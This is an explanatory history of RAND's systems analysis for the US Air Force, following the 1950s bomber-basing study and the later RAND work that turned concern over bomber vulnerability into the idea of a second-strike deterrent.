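# RAND systems analysis and its effect on American nuclear strategy

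## What was systems analysis, and what did military planners believe before it?

Systems analysis is a method for comparing the cost and effectiveness of whole alternative ways to reach an objective when both the objective and future conditions are uncertain. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research organization in Santa Monica, California, developed it for the US Air Force in the late 1940s and the 1950s. They mainly studied nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Nobody had fought such a war, so they relied on explicit calculation, whereas earlier military analysts had relied on battle reports. In their best-known study, they concluded in the early 1950s that a Soviet attack could destroy the American bomber force on its own airfields. Robert McNamara brought the method and several of its practitioners into the Pentagon when he became Secretary of Defense in 1961.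 By the end of that decade, the method had many critics inside and outside the armed services.

RAND began because General Henry Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces in the Second World War, worried that the scientists who had helped him would go back to universities and industry afterward. According to American Heritage's *Scientists At War*, he had thirty million dollars left in his wartime research budget and pledged ten million of it to a new civilian group inside the Douglas Aircraft Company. INFORMS's *RAND Corporation* dates the Project RAND contract to December 1945. RAND became an independent nonprofit corporation in May 1948 and took over the contract from Douglas that November. By then it was adding economists and social scientists to its mathematicians and engineers.

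The Air Force gave RAND unusually loose terms. *Project AIR FORCE* (1996), a RAND anniversary volume, describes a mandate covering nearly everything the Air Force did, ready access to its decision-makers, and as much freedom as possible for RAND to choose its own subjects. In Digby's collection *Early RAND* (2001), Ed Barlow, who joined the staff early on, recalls that RAND's president, Frank Collbohm, would not let the Air Force dictate either the questions or the answers. Collbohm also wanted no other client, and the staff understood that they would not discuss their findings outside Air Force circles, so they mostly kept any disagreement with the Air Force within those circles.

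The part of the service that mattered most to their work was the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which operated the long-range nuclear bombers and, later, the land-based missiles. SAC took its name in March 1946. The official history, *Building a Strategic Air Force* (Moody, 1995), dates the decision to build a strong atomic striking force with intercontinental reach to the end of 1947. Tight budgets held the force back until the Korean War began in 1950. In 1951 SAC was growing under General Curtis LeMay and flew a mix of propeller-driven bombers and the first jets. The jets were faster but had short range, and many of them needed overseas airfields to reach targets in the Soviet Union.

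### From combat data to wars nobody had fought

RAND's founders had in mind the success of operations research, the quantitative study of how best to use existing equipment on a well-defined task. American Heritage recounts a British example from 1941, when Coastal Command aircraft were attacking German submarines but damaging few of them. Crews set their depth charges to explode at 100 feet, because a submarine usually sighted the aircraft about two minutes before the attack and could dive that far in that time. The physicist P. M. S. Blackett and his colleagues found from combat data that this reasoning was correct on average but led to the wrong setting. After two minutes' warning, a submarine was out of sight and the pilot would almost certainly miss it. Crews could still hit the submarines they had surprised, but those had reached only about 25 feet. Coastal Command reset the charges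 to 25 feet, and the results improved so much that captured German crews thought the British had a new explosive.

Blackett had records of past attacks, nobody disputed that the aim was to sink submarines, and the next few weeks of flying would show whether he was wrong. American analysts with the Eighth Air Force in England had the same advantages. They measured bombing accuracy from photographs taken automatically on each bomb run. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Question of What to Target* reports that by October 1944, 41.5 percent of visually aimed bombs were landing within 1,000 feet of the aim point.

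*Systems Analysis and Policy Planning* (Quade and Boucher 1968), a textbook that grew out of RAND's courses for officers, traces the new name, systems analysis, to the first postwar studies, which dealt with weapon systems the Air Force might develop. Because development takes years, an analyst choosing a bomber for the late 1950s could not know what defenses it would meet, or even be certain what its commanders would want it to do. Around 1950 RAND analysts went further and studied national strategy itself. Experienced military analysts in the Pentagon were cool to this, saying that strategy was an art and would remain one.

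The textbook explains the difference between operations research and systems analysis with the example of buying a washing machine. A man who has decided to buy one can estimate what each model will cost over five years, compare that with its capacity, and find the best buy. If he has decided only to raise his family's standard of living, he might choose a car, a piano or a trip to Europe, and the hard part is working out what the family wants. Alain Enthoven, who ran systems analysis at the Pentagon in the 1960s, made the same point using submarines. Operations research can find the best way to hunt them in a given area because the only value judgment it needs is that killing enemy submarines is desirable. He thought that in national policy, analysis can only trace the implications of the alternatives.

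Quade and Boucher acknowledge that military systems analysis has no way to test its validity. They argue, in its defense, that experience of large-scale war with earlier weapons could no longer show a commander how many missiles he would need to destroy a set of targets, and he could not find out by trying. This is a good argument for calculating, but calculation could not fully replace experience. If Blackett had made a mistake, the next month of attacks would have corrected it, whereas a mistaken model of nuclear war could stand for years.

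### The choice of a criterion

*Military Systems Analysis* (Quade, 1963), a survey for military officers, divides the work into four stages: formulating the problem, searching for data, building a model and exploring its consequences, and interpreting the result. Analysts spend most of their time on the model, but Albert Wohlstetter, a RAND analyst who led the study of bomber bases, thought the stages before and after it were more critical. The result depends a good deal on the criterion, the measure used to rank the alternatives.

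Wohlstetter (1958), in *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design*, shows why with the history of the B-36 bomber. Air Force planners conceived it in April 1941 as a hedge against the fall of Britain, with a range of 10,000 miles and a load of 10,000 pounds of high explosive. They later wanted it as a hedge against failure in the Pacific, then against trouble with the B-29 bomber, and after 1945 to carry atomic bombs to the Soviet Union without foreign airfields. By the late 1940s some officers preferred the B-29 because it was faster, and others the B-36 because it flew farther. Both groups were right about their aircraft, but with any given technology, more range meant less of something else. The dispute was about how much speed to give up for a mile of range, which is the rate of exchange that a criterion fixes.

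A systems analysis has to compare a great many designs. Wohlstetter cites a lecture in which Charles Hitch, the head of RAND's economics division, counted the alternatives in an ordinary comparison of future weapons as four to the tenth power, or 1,048,576. Ten features with four possible values each would produce that many.

Edwin Paxson, a RAND mathematician, completed *Strategic Bombing Systems Analysis* in 1950. INFORMS describes it as the first major systems analysis and the source of the name. According to Invention & Technology's *How Rand Invented The Postwar World*, Paxson used the term for the study of a military operation together with all the activities around it. His project needed more computing power than then existed, and it helped prompt RAND to build its own computer, the JOHNNIAC. Historians commonly say his team compared more than 400,000 combinations of bomber and bomb.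 The team favored a cheap, rather slow turboprop bomber, with propellers driven by turbine engines, that the Air Force could buy in large numbers. It also recommended decoys to help hide the bombers from the defenders.

The Air Force wanted fast, high-flying jets and rejected the recommendation. Many of its senior officers were pilots, and they objected that Paxson had ranked the aircraft by the damage they would do for a given budget and had set no value on the crews' lives.

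An example with invented figures shows how much such an omission can matter. Suppose 90 bombers must reach their targets in one raid. A slow bomber costs $2 million, and the defenses shoot down 40 percent of them on the way in. A fast bomber costs $5 million, and the defenses shoot down 10 percent. The slow fleet then needs 150 aircraft and costs $300 million, while the fast fleet needs 100 and costs $500 million. If cost is the only criterion, the slow bomber is clearly better. But the slow fleet loses 60 crews and the fast one loses 10. The extra $200 million saves 50 crews, at $4 million each, so anyone who values a crew at more than that should choose the fast bomber, even though the engineering and arithmetic are the same.

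The pilots therefore had a real argument, regardless of their attachment to jets. RAND analysts came to call the difficulty the criterion problem, and it has no technical solution because somebody has to decide what is worth counting. There was also a case against picking one best design so early. *The Development of the B-52 and Jet Propulsion* (Mandeles 1998) traces the bomber that the Air Force did buy through years of disputed and changing requirements, during which jet engines entered the design. This untidy process kept the Air Force from settling on one aircraft too soon and allowed it to use new knowledge.

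### Two ways to check a ranking

Analysts could not test their results against a war, so they checked how much the results depended on their own assumptions. In a sensitivity test, they recalculated with different assumptions to see whether the ranking of alternatives changed. In what RAND called a fortiori analysis, they settled doubtful points in favor of the alternative they expected to lose. If it lost anyway, the case against it was stronger. *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location* (Wohlstetter and Rowen, 1952), a memorandum from the early work on bomber bases, contains a small example of each method.

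They were using two measures of cost. Cost per bomber was the cost of buying and operating an aircraft for four years, including its share of base defense and any refueling it needed. Cost per sortie divided that sum by the number of missions the aircraft could fly in a given time, such as a month. The appropriate measure depends on how long the campaign lasts. If it is a single strike, how soon a bomber can fly again doesn't matter. If it lasts for weeks, a bomber based near its targets can fly as many missions as several based far away.

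Colleagues had objected that time was unimportant, so Wohlstetter and Rowen recalculated without it, comparing cost per bomber instead of cost per sortie. Bombers that flew from the United States and refueled in the air had cost more than ten times as much per sortie as bombers based overseas, and they still cost more than four times as much per bomber. B-47 jets based in the United States that landed at overseas airfields for fuel had cost, by a very rough calculation, about two and a half times as much per sortie as B-47s stationed overseas. Without the time factor, these two systems cost about the same, and Wohlstetter and Rowen concluded that they had no clear economic grounds for choosing between them.

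The analysts made an a fortiori comparison of air and ground refueling for B-47s flying from Limestone, Maine, to Leningrad. They expected ground refueling to be cheaper, so they chose assumptions that favored air refueling. They assumed that aircraft landing for fuel had to fly a detour, while aircraft meeting a tanker flew straight and refueled without waiting. Air refueling still came out about 3.7 times as expensive, on either measure. This method protects a conclusion only against errors in the factors the analyst has thought to include. The memorandum says that estimates of the main bases' vulnerability remained uncertain.

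### What planners assumed in 1951

The Air Force gave little thought to vulnerability. As Moody describes the view of those years, deterrence meant having a striking force powerful enough to overawe an aggressor and so prevent war. Planners judged that force by the number of bombers, their performance and the readiness of their crews before any attack. They seldom asked how many bombers would still be able to fly after the Soviet Union had struck first.

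In the first years after 1945, Wohlstetter recalls, American planners assumed that the enemy had no atomic bombs and could attack the United States and its bases only with high explosive. They expected such attacks to wear down American forces slowly, until American atomic attacks on Soviet industry and government interrupted them. An airfield near the front might lose aircraft week by week, but nobody expected to lose a whole wing in one raid. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, so the assumption was out of date by the time the Air Force was planning its bases for the 1950s.

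The war plan still put the bombers close to their targets. In peacetime many SAC wings were stationed, maintained and launched from operating bases in the United States, but in war they were to move to operating bases overseas, and the Air Force was spending a considerable amount on airlift to move them quickly. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force Chief of Staff, explained why to a Senate hearing in a passage that Wohlstetter and Rowen quote. He said an aircraft that had to refuel two or three times in the air would fly two or three missions a month instead of 15 or 20, and the Air Force would have to be five or six times as large. RAND estimated a smaller advantage for overseas bombers, which would fly a little over two and a half times as many missions.

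All this assumed that SAC would have time to move. Carl Builder, a RAND analyst, writes in RAND's anniversary volume that planners implicitly assumed they would have enough warning to launch their bombers before the Soviets launched theirs, in effect a first strike. His account deserves some caution, because he was describing an unwritten assumption more than forty years later, in a book that celebrates RAND's part in overturning it. But the mobility plan supports him, since planners who expected an attack without warning would hardly have counted on having time to move bombers across an ocean first.

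In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND to help choose sites for new overseas bases. It expected the answer to be a set of airfields, with bombers assigned to each, that would make an attack on the Soviet Union as effective as possible. The resulting report, *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954), measured the distances from the bases to their targets and sources of supply, and also to the points from which the enemy could attack them.

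## What did the bomber basing study calculate?

Wohlstetter and colleagues calculated the cost of destroying a set of Soviet industrial targets from each of four systems of air bases while Soviet bombers were attacking those bases. The cheapest system kept the bombers on operating bases in the United States and landed them overseas only to refuel. RAND issued the full report, R-266, in April 1954. It covers the force the Air Force expected to have between 1956 and 1961.

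### The planned force and the alternatives

By 1956 SAC expected to have about 1,600 B-47s (including reconnaissance versions), some 300 of the larger B-36s, one wing of the new B-52s and about 720 KC-97 tankers. The B-47 caused most of the difficulty because, carrying an atomic bomb, it could reach a target only 1,750 nautical miles away (about 2,000 ordinary miles) and return without refueling. Along routes that would keep losses down, Soviet industrial targets were between 3,300 and more than 6,000 nautical miles from the American bases.

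In peacetime about three-quarters of the B-47s would stay on some 30 bases in the United States, and the rest would take turns overseas. At the outbreak of war nearly all the combat-ready wings would fly to a network of about 70 overseas bases. About half of these were operating bases, and at the others bombers would only stop on the way to or from a target. Each wing needed about 40 transport flights to bring its people and equipment, and its bombers would wait at the new base for several days before their first strike. The Air Force had begun to change this plan by the time the report appeared, so the analysts called it the formerly programmed system. They used it as their starting point and compared four other ways of basing the B-47:

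- advanced overseas operating bases, on the sites already planned but with stronger defenses;
- intermediate overseas operating bases, farther from the Soviet border;
- operating bases in the United States, with tankers supplying all the extra fuel in the air;
- operating bases in the United States, with overseas refueling bases and a few tankers for the most remote targets.

For each basing system, the study measured the distances from the base to the targets, the best points for entering Soviet defenses, the source of supplies in the United States, and the airfields from which Soviet bombers could attack the base.

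The analysts' main criterion was the cost of destroying most of a fixed list of targets within two months. The usual list had 100 aiming points and covered much of the Soviet Union's steel, petroleum, aircraft engines and motor vehicles. *A Little Answer and Some Big Questions for the Target Systems Analysis* (1952), a working paper for RAND's target analysts, sets out a list of this kind, with six aiming points in Moscow, three in Leningrad and three in the oil city of Baku. The cost covered three years of buying and operating the bombers, tankers, bases and defenses. To account for expected losses, the analysts added to each system's cost the price of the spare bombers that would have to be bought in advance to replace those the enemy destroyed in the air or on the ground.

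Nobody could forecast the total confidently. Competent analysts disagreed by a factor of ten about the share of bombers that Soviet defenses would shoot down. Wohlstetter and his colleagues therefore looked for differences between systems that were large enough to hold under any likely answer to such questions, and they cared more about which system was clearly better than about how much better it was.

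### The cost of reaching the targets

The Air Force could reach distant targets by building a larger bomber, refueling in flight, or landing on the way to refuel. The larger bomber was a poor choice because its cost rose faster and faster with range and its size made it easier to intercept.

Refueling raises the cost in steps, because the Air Force must add a tanker each time the bomber's fuel falls short. Operating the B-47 at a radius of 3,600 nautical miles cost three times as much as operating it at its unrefueled radius of 1,750. A radius of 4,200 cost five times as much, and 5,200 cost ten times as much. A budget that supports 100 bombers at the shortest radius supports only 10 at the longest. Each additional tanker also extends the range by less than the one before. These figures leave out any bombers that miss their tankers or turn back.

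The 1952 RAND working paper argues that analysts too often asked only whether a bomber could reach a target, and so missed these jumps in cost. B-47s flying from the United States needed an average of two and a half refuelings to reach the targets on the paper's list, and some targets took five. Seven of the 100 aiming points, mostly around Baku, were out of reach even with refueling.

Landing to refuel was far cheaper than refueling in the air, because the Air Force could ship fuel to a base near the targets long before a war, while a tanker had to fly it out when the bomber needed it. Building, equipping and running a refueling base added about 15 percent to the three-year cost of a B-47 wing based in the United States, before any spending on defense or repairs.

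The analysts then estimated the cost of a whole summer campaign to destroy 80 percent of the industrial targets, using the same bombers and American bases for air and ground refueling. The campaign cost 3.2 times as much with air refueling as with ground refueling. Extending the bombers' range cost about six times as much. The air-refueled force also lost more bombers, because the cheapest approach was to send smaller raids that needed fewer tankers, and Soviet fighters could shoot down a larger share of a small raid. The extra losses came to about 30 percent of the value of the bombers in the ground-refueled force.

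The gap had been wider in earlier estimates. In their 1952 memorandum, Wohlstetter and Rowen put the cost of tankers at 24 times the cost of refueling bases for one sample mission, but said they did not expect the figure to hold once they costed full campaigns. The ratio fell to about six in the 1954 campaign estimate, and to about two and a half when the analysts added the cost of fighters, shelters and buried fuel tanks for the refueling bases. The three measures are not strictly comparable, but fuller accounting removed most of the refueling bases' cost advantage and still left a large one.

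### Routes and supplies

The shortest routes from the United States enter the Soviet Union from the north. In summer, bombers on those routes would have to fly in daylight, when the Soviet Union could use far more of its fighters. Bombers that landed to refuel at bases to the south could cross the defenses in the dark with little or no detour. Refueling bases all around the Soviet Union's borders would also force it to spread out its fighters, which it could gather in the north if every bomber had to come from there.

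The analysts assumed the best route for air refueling. A detour that shortened the flight over Soviet defenses required more tankers per bomber, but it also reduced bomber losses, so the force could be smaller and needed fewer tankers in total. Even on that route, air refueling cost far more than ground refueling.

Operating a wing from an overseas base in peacetime cost over 50 percent more than operating it at home, because it required extra facilities, transport aircraft and supporting forces. Once the wing was overseas, costs were little different whether supplies traveled a short way or 10,000 miles. The Arctic was an exception, because building a base there could cost five times as much as elsewhere.

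These results already favored B-47s that landed overseas only for fuel over B-47s stationed there, a comparison Wohlstetter and Rowen had left open in 1952. In the 1954 campaigns, the system of stationing bombers overseas cost about 40 percent more, even though the analysts assumed that its bombers could fly twice as often and that no Soviet bombs hit any base.

### Losses at home

At the start of a war, fewer than 30 airfields would hold the whole atomic striking force. The analysts expected the Soviet Union to have about 400 atomic bombs in 1956, though they thought it might have as few as 200 or as many as 800. Even with 200, it could drop one on every important airfield.

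Wohlstetter and colleagues calculated that, on most bases, one 40-kiloton bomb, with the force of 40,000 tons of TNT, would on average destroy or seriously damage at least 80 percent of the aircraft in the open. They assumed a circular error probable (CEP) of 4,000 feet, meaning that half of the bombs would land more than three-quarters of a mile from the aim point. Bases were vulnerable to a single bomb because the Air Force had parked its aircraft close together to save on paving and had instructed planners to keep buildings near one another so that people had less far to walk.

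The bombers' best protection was to leave their bases before an attack arrived. SAC planned to fly them away when radar detected one, and an appendix to the report estimates how long each step of the warning would take. Air Defense Command would need 10 to 15 minutes to collect enough sightings of unidentified aircraft, and its commander perhaps five more to declare them hostile. SAC headquarters would then take about 10 minutes to receive the message, judge it and decide which units should leave. The whole process would take about half an hour during office hours, but might take an hour or more at night or on a weekend, when the commanders had to come in first. Eighteen of the American bases were near a coast or the Canadian border, where they would have less than two hours' warning and in some cases less than one. Within an hour of the order, about 65 percent of the aircraft could take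 off from a base with one wing, and about half from a base with two.

Radar coverage also had gaps. Bombers flying in low from the south could reach bases in Texas or Georgia without crossing any low-altitude coverage on the border, so the bases might have no warning before the first explosion.

The report's best-known figures describe a mass attack that put 120 bombs on SAC's American bases. The analysts estimated that the Air Force would lose 75 to 85 percent of its medium bombers without adequate warning and less than 20 percent with it. If the Soviet Union sent 300 to 500 bombers against the whole country, at high altitude and by direct routes, and committed 30 to 60 bombs to SAC's bases, the estimated loss was 20 to 30 percent, provided that the evacuation went as planned. But 50 to 100 bombers that flew low or around the edge of the radar coverage might destroy 70 percent or more, so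 a Soviet planner could gain more by shortening the warning than by adding bombs.

### Why overseas bases fared worse

Aircraft overseas were just as fragile and had much less time to get away. Many of the bases would have no more than 45 minutes' warning of a high-altitude attack and 15 minutes or less of a low-altitude one. About five-sixths of the bases were within 100 miles of the sea, where radar coverage was thin.

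Even good radar would not have made evacuation work. A wing deep inside the United States could wait to see whether an unidentified aircraft was part of a large raid, but for a wing in England, that aircraft might be minutes away with an atomic bomb. The wing in England would have to take off for every reconnaissance flight, feint and unrecognized American plane. The analysts doubted that a unit could evacuate even once a week in wartime and still prepare its missions.

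Under the Air Force plan, B-47s might also spend up to three days at overseas bases before their first strike. The analysts estimated that the Air Force would lose about 20 percent of them to a heavy attack with conventional explosives during that time, or about 75 percent to a large atomic attack. The survivors would return to the same bases after each mission and face further attacks.

Moving the bases back to intermediate locations would have done little to protect them from atomic attack. The Soviet air force consisted mostly of short-range aircraft, and it could send only about 6 percent as many against a base 900 nautical miles away as against one at 350. That reduction would have been excellent protection against ordinary bombs, which do their damage gradually, but a single aircraft with an atomic bomb could wreck a base. Warning mattered more than the number of aircraft within range,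 and it improved sharply only when a base was well inside the American radar network. The intermediate bases were outside it.

Dividing the bomber wings among more operating bases did not solve the problem either, because it saved many aircraft from an attack with 30 bombs but very few from one with 120. A broader package of shelters, radar, fighters and more widely spaced parking did better. It raised the cost per bomber bought by 30 percent but lowered the cost per surviving bomber by 35 percent. But all these measures left the aircraft on the ground when the bombs fell, and the Soviet Union could overcome them with more or bigger bombs.

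Bombers at refueling bases were supposed to leave before the Soviet Union could attack them. Air Force intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union would need at least four and a half hours to notice bombers landing in Britain, order an attack and reach them, and at least ten and a half hours for French Morocco. With enough fuel hydrants, a B-47 wing could refuel in two hours. SAC could also use its bases in an irregular order, send out decoy flights and leave dummy B-47s on the empty airfields.

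The Soviet Union might bomb the empty bases instead. But a refueling base had little to hit except runways, buried fuel and a few shelters. A B-47 with a reduced load could still take off from 6,000 feet of undamaged runway. The analysts considered a case with 60 refueling bases, half of which had two runways. An attacker with accurate bombing would need about 300 bombs of roughly five megatons each to be 80 percent sure of putting 35 of the bases out of use. Protecting a base to this standard would cost about $10 million.

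### Why no single distance gave the answer

Considered separately, the distances favor different base locations. The cost of reaching the targets favors bases as close to them as possible, while the choice of routes favors bases all around the Soviet Union, especially to the south. Supply costs and the danger of attack both favor bases in the United States. An analyst who considered only the danger would choose air refueling, which leaves nothing overseas to bomb but requires enormous spending on tankers. Bases at a middle distance were nearly as easy to destroy as the forward ones and needed many more tankers, although they look like a sensible compromise.

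Ground refueling did well because it keeps bombers and crews, which are expensive and easy to destroy, far from the enemy except for a few hours at a time. Only the fuel and runways stay near the targets, and they are cheap and hard to destroy. An operating base keeps them all in one place. Finding this answer required working out all four costs for each job that a base does. The Air Force had asked where to put its bases, but much of the answer concerned how bombers should use them.

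### The systems under attack

Wohlstetter and colleagues then calculated what each system would cost if it had to destroy the industrial targets while the Soviet Union struck first and kept attacking. They repeated the calculation with different numbers of Soviet bombs aimed at SAC. The table gives the three-year cost in billions of dollars, excluding the value of what the Air Force already owned.

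| B-47 system | 30 bombs | 120 bombs | 240 bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bases, ground refueling | 18.3 | 22.3 | 30.2 |
| Advanced overseas operating bases | 28.4 | 42.5 | 59.8 |
| US bases, air refueling | 36.0 | 41.8 | 59.6 |
| Intermediate bases around the Soviet Union | 32.0 | 50.2 | not given |
| Intermediate bases in Labrador and Newfoundland | 50.5 | 73.6 | not given |

Ground refueling was cheapest every time, but the order of the other systems depended on the size of the attack. Against 30 bombs, advanced overseas bases were clearly better than air refueling, and against 120 the two cost about the same. Increasing the attack from 30 bombs to 120 added $14 billion to the cost of the advanced overseas system and $4 billion to the cost of ground refueling. Most of the difference came from bombers destroyed on the ground. To replace them, the overseas system needed 580 spare B-47s in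 the lighter attack and 1,500 in the heavier one, while the ground-refueled system needed 40 and 395.

Several assumptions favored the losing systems. The analysts assumed that multiple refuelings in flight would work, which nobody had shown on this scale. They counted the overseas system's lost bombers but left out much of the disruption from wrecked workshops and dead or injured crews. The 240-bomb case is less even-handed, because they allowed the Soviet Union two strikes for every one by the overseas system but kept the ratio at one to one for the other systems. The ranking was the same at 120 bombs with equal numbers of strikes, so it does not depend on the 240-bomb case. It was also the same for the larger bombers. Air refueling cost at least 70 percent more than ground refueling for both the B-52 and the B-36.

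The analysts then reversed the criterion, fixing the budget for each B-47 system at $40 billion and calculating how many targets it could destroy if it faced a 120-bomb attack. The system using ground refueling could destroy 501 targets, the one using advanced overseas bases 165, and the one using air refueling 88. The usual list had only 100 aiming points, so the figure of 501 is better read as a measure of spare capacity rather than a plan.

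The gap was wider than in the cost comparison because defenses can handle only so many bombers at once. Suppose, for illustration, that they can shoot down 100 bombers in a raid. Then 50 get through if 150 attack and 200 get through if 300 attack, so doubling the raid quadruples the number that get through. This effect favors a system in which most of the money goes to bombers that actually fly over one that requires heavy spending on tankers or base defenses. For either the ground-refueled or the overseas system, $40 billion could buy nearly 3,800 B-47s. The ground-refueled system had 3,137 of them in its striking force, while the overseas system had 1,000 because it needed 1,950 to replace aircraft destroyed on the ground and the rest to replace those shot down.

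### When the forecasts were wrong

The comparisons so far assumed that planners knew in advance how strong the enemy would be and had bought the right number of spare bombers for each system. The analysts thought this unrealistic, so they also tested forces planned for one level of Soviet strength against another. When the Soviet Union was stronger than expected, the $40 billion ground-refueling force still destroyed roughly 260 targets, compared with 67 for overseas bases and 13 for air refueling. Air refueling suffered most because the force had just enough tankers for the planned raids and could not launch larger ones. When the Soviet Union was weaker than expected, all three systems did much better, with ground refueling still first and overseas bases second.

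This is a more demanding sensitivity test than changing the number of bombs. It examines which force the Air Force should choose if it does not trust its own intelligence, which it had little reason to trust in 1954.

Another objection was that allies might withdraw permission to use the refueling bases, so the analysts tested that case too. If the ground-refueled force lost every base within about 2,000 miles of the Soviet Union's southern side, it still destroyed 478 targets. If it lost every overseas base, it could convert some of its B-47s into tankers and send the rest on one-way missions, after which they would head for the nearest neutral country. It then destroyed 206 targets, more than twice as many as the force built for air refueling. This comparison is a little unfair because the air-refueled bombers flew home, but it does show that a country could rely on refueling bases without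 depending on them completely.

The analysts also rejected the argument that SAC could destroy the Soviet bombers first and then move safely to overseas bases. The Soviet Union could protect its bombers with the same measures they were recommending for SAC. It would probably also strike first, and it knew where the American bases were, while American intelligence on Soviet airfields came partly from German wartime photographs. In the analysts' calculations, SAC destroyed most of the industrial targets before it destroyed the Soviet air force, so the forward bases became safe only when there was little left for them to do.

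### The recommendation and its limits

Wohlstetter and colleagues recommended that the Air Force keep its operating bases in the United States, use its overseas sites mainly for refueling, and add more refueling bases in northeast Africa and farther south and east. This plan required about as many bombers as were already on order and somewhat fewer tankers. Relying on air refueling instead might have required as many as 1,700 B-36-type tankers.

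They also wanted SAC to leave its bases sooner. The evacuation order should follow automatically when the number of unidentified aircraft passed a set limit, which might be low enough to produce two or three false alarms a year that would serve as drills. Crews should save the aircraft first and load them for war afterward. Bases with poor warning should always have enough people to fly the bombers out, and some wings should move inland.

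In the final comparisons, the analysts assumed that every American base was well inside the radar network and that its wing had practiced evacuation. Neither was true of the force as planned. Without those improvements, the ground-refueled system could lose most of its bombers before any reached a refueling base. The ranking of the systems is more reliable than the costs, because the other systems also started the war with bombers in the United States, but the low losses in the table depend on improvements that the Air Force had yet to make.

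The choice of targets also mattered. Nearly all the detailed campaigns were against industry. The analysts agreed that overseas operating bases had an advantage in slowing a Soviet army advancing into Western Europe, when SAC would have to hit moving or urgent targets in coordination with other forces. The same was true of a war with conventional bombs, as in Korea, where the most important factor is how often each aircraft can fly. They reasonably argued that the Air Force could turn a refueling base into an operating base if necessary, though they did not cost those wars in the same detail.

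The RAND analysts expected their proposed defenses to hold through the 1950s. They cautioned that in the 1960s the Soviet Union might have a long-range missile that arrived with practically no warning, and that flying the bombers away would then no longer be enough. They excluded that problem from the study, but a 1956 follow-up addressed it.

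## How did a study of air bases become a theory of deterrence?

The change began with the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which neither country had yet built. Even before RAND issued the full basing report in April 1954, its analysts Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) took a first look at the missile in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*. They concluded that it would defeat the defenses they were recommending for SAC in the 1950s. Better radar near the bases would give two and a half to three minutes' warning of a missile, which they wrote "would barely permit even prayer." About 150 missiles could destroy more than 80 percent of the bombers.

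They then asked how each government would behave if it knew this. The United States could not expect to hurt the Soviet Union much unless it struck first, which would make American leaders "trigger happy." Soviet leaders would be just as quick to strike, since any delay would give the United States a chance to go first. They wrote that a vulnerable SAC was "an urgent invitation." The basing study had treated vulnerability as an expense, but they now saw it as a possible cause of war.

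### Forces owned and forces left

Wohlstetter's group developed the argument in a classified RAND report, *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (R-290, 1956). Many officials believed that the Soviet Union could not threaten SAC until 1958 or 1959, when its long-range air force would match SAC in numbers and quality. The analysts answered that this comparison was irrelevant to deterrence, because one atomic bomb from an obsolete aircraft could destroy a whole base of modern jets. The United States needed to be able to retaliate with the forces that survived an enemy's first attack, an ability strategists came to call a second-strike capability.

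The country with more bombers before a surprise attack can have fewer after it. In an invented example, one country has 1,500 bombers and would lose 95 percent of them in such an attack, while another has 500 and would lose 20 percent. The first would have 75 bombers left and the second would have 400.

The new measure also changed the case for buying more bombers. A large, unprotected SAC would be very dangerous to the Soviet Union but could do little harm after being attacked first. The analysts wrote that a Soviet leader facing such a force "could win if and only if he struck first." Adding bombers to the same crowded airfields would therefore give him more reason to attack without much increasing the retaliation he would face.

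Some people thought the United States could avoid the problem by striking first when it saw an attack coming. RAND's analysts doubted that an American government could decide on war that quickly or keep the decision secret while it consulted. The United States would also need a protected SAC to discourage a Soviet attack while it prepared to strike.

Official war games had been more reassuring. In some of them, even at the highest levels, SAC still struck back after the Soviet Union had devastated the United States. The analysts objected that the designers had assumed SAC would have warning of an attack instead of letting the attacker try to reduce that warning. Many of the games sent Soviet bombers straight into the American defenses to give those defenses practice.

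### Attacks on the bombers

For their own simulations, the analysts worked with engineers, physicists, meteorologists and Air Force officers who had flown bombers. They planned each attack on maps, with routes, altitudes, winds and navigation checkpoints, and sent the bombers where American radar was weakest. The table gives the main results for attacks on bases in the United States.

| Year | Soviet attack | Estimated result |
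|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 148 bombers through gaps in the radar | 95 percent of aircraft lost |
| 1956 | 56 bombers, flying singly | 86 percent of bombers destroyed or damaged |
| 1956 | 300 bombers by fairly direct routes | 37 percent of the force escapes, hardly any of it ready to fight |
| 1961 | 300 bombers flying around the Arctic radar line, SAC not on alert | just over 30 percent of bombers survive |
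| 1961 | 250 missiles, one-third of SAC on 15-minute alert | about 70 percent of bombers and tankers damaged |

In the first case, the bombers attacked 35 places in the United States that held SAC units and most of the stored bombs. They came at night, at a little over 1,000 feet, with three to eight aircraft assigned to each target. On average, the first bombs fell half an hour after the bombers first appeared on radar. After subtracting aircraft that broke down, got lost or were shot down, and bombs that failed, the analysts calculated that 102 bombs exploded over their targets. The few American aircraft that survived had no bombs and were not ready for combat. The raid used about a fifth of the estimated Soviet bomber force, and two-thirds of the aircraft were Bulls, an older type with short range.

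The analysts also modeled the same raid with four hours' warning for SAC, since an alert observer might have detected it. Most of SAC's aircraft escaped in this case, but at most 12 percent were ready to fight. The rest had to land to collect fuel, bombs or crew members, and a second wave of 100 Bull bombers attacked the airfields they were likely to use. An aircraft that escaped was of little use in retaliation unless it could also land safely and take off again.

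The smallest raid relied instead on looking like ordinary air traffic. Its 56 bombers flew far apart and attacked SAC's 29 bases, usually two to a base. Only one bomber would have shown up as an unidentified aircraft early enough to give useful warning, and air defense officers saw unidentified aircraft all the time.

Several of RAND's assumptions favored the defense. For example, the analysts assumed that American fighters would do about five times as well as they had in a recent exercise. But they also favored the attacker by assuming that Soviet crews could carry out such a closely timed operation on the first attempt, and that Soviet planners knew where the radar gaps were. The results show what a skilled attacker could have done. The analysts wrote that they did not think an attack was imminent.

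### How 250 missiles could damage most of SAC

By 1961 SAC expected to have 55 bases in the United States. The simulated missile attack on them can be approximately reconstructed with a formula that Wohlstetter and Hoffman had already used in 1954. If warheads scatter around the aim point in the usual bell-shaped pattern, the chance that one lands close enough to destroy a small target is:

kill probability = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

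R is the lethal radius, the greatest distance at which the explosion destroys the target. When R equals the CEP, the formula gives one-half, as the definition of CEP requires.

The analysts expected a Soviet missile with a one-megaton warhead and a CEP of 5 nautical miles. Its explosion would put a parked B-47 or B-52 out of action up to about 4.5 nautical miles away (R). R/CEP is then 0.9 and its square is 0.81, which gives a kill probability of 0.43, close to the analysts' own figure of about 40 percent.

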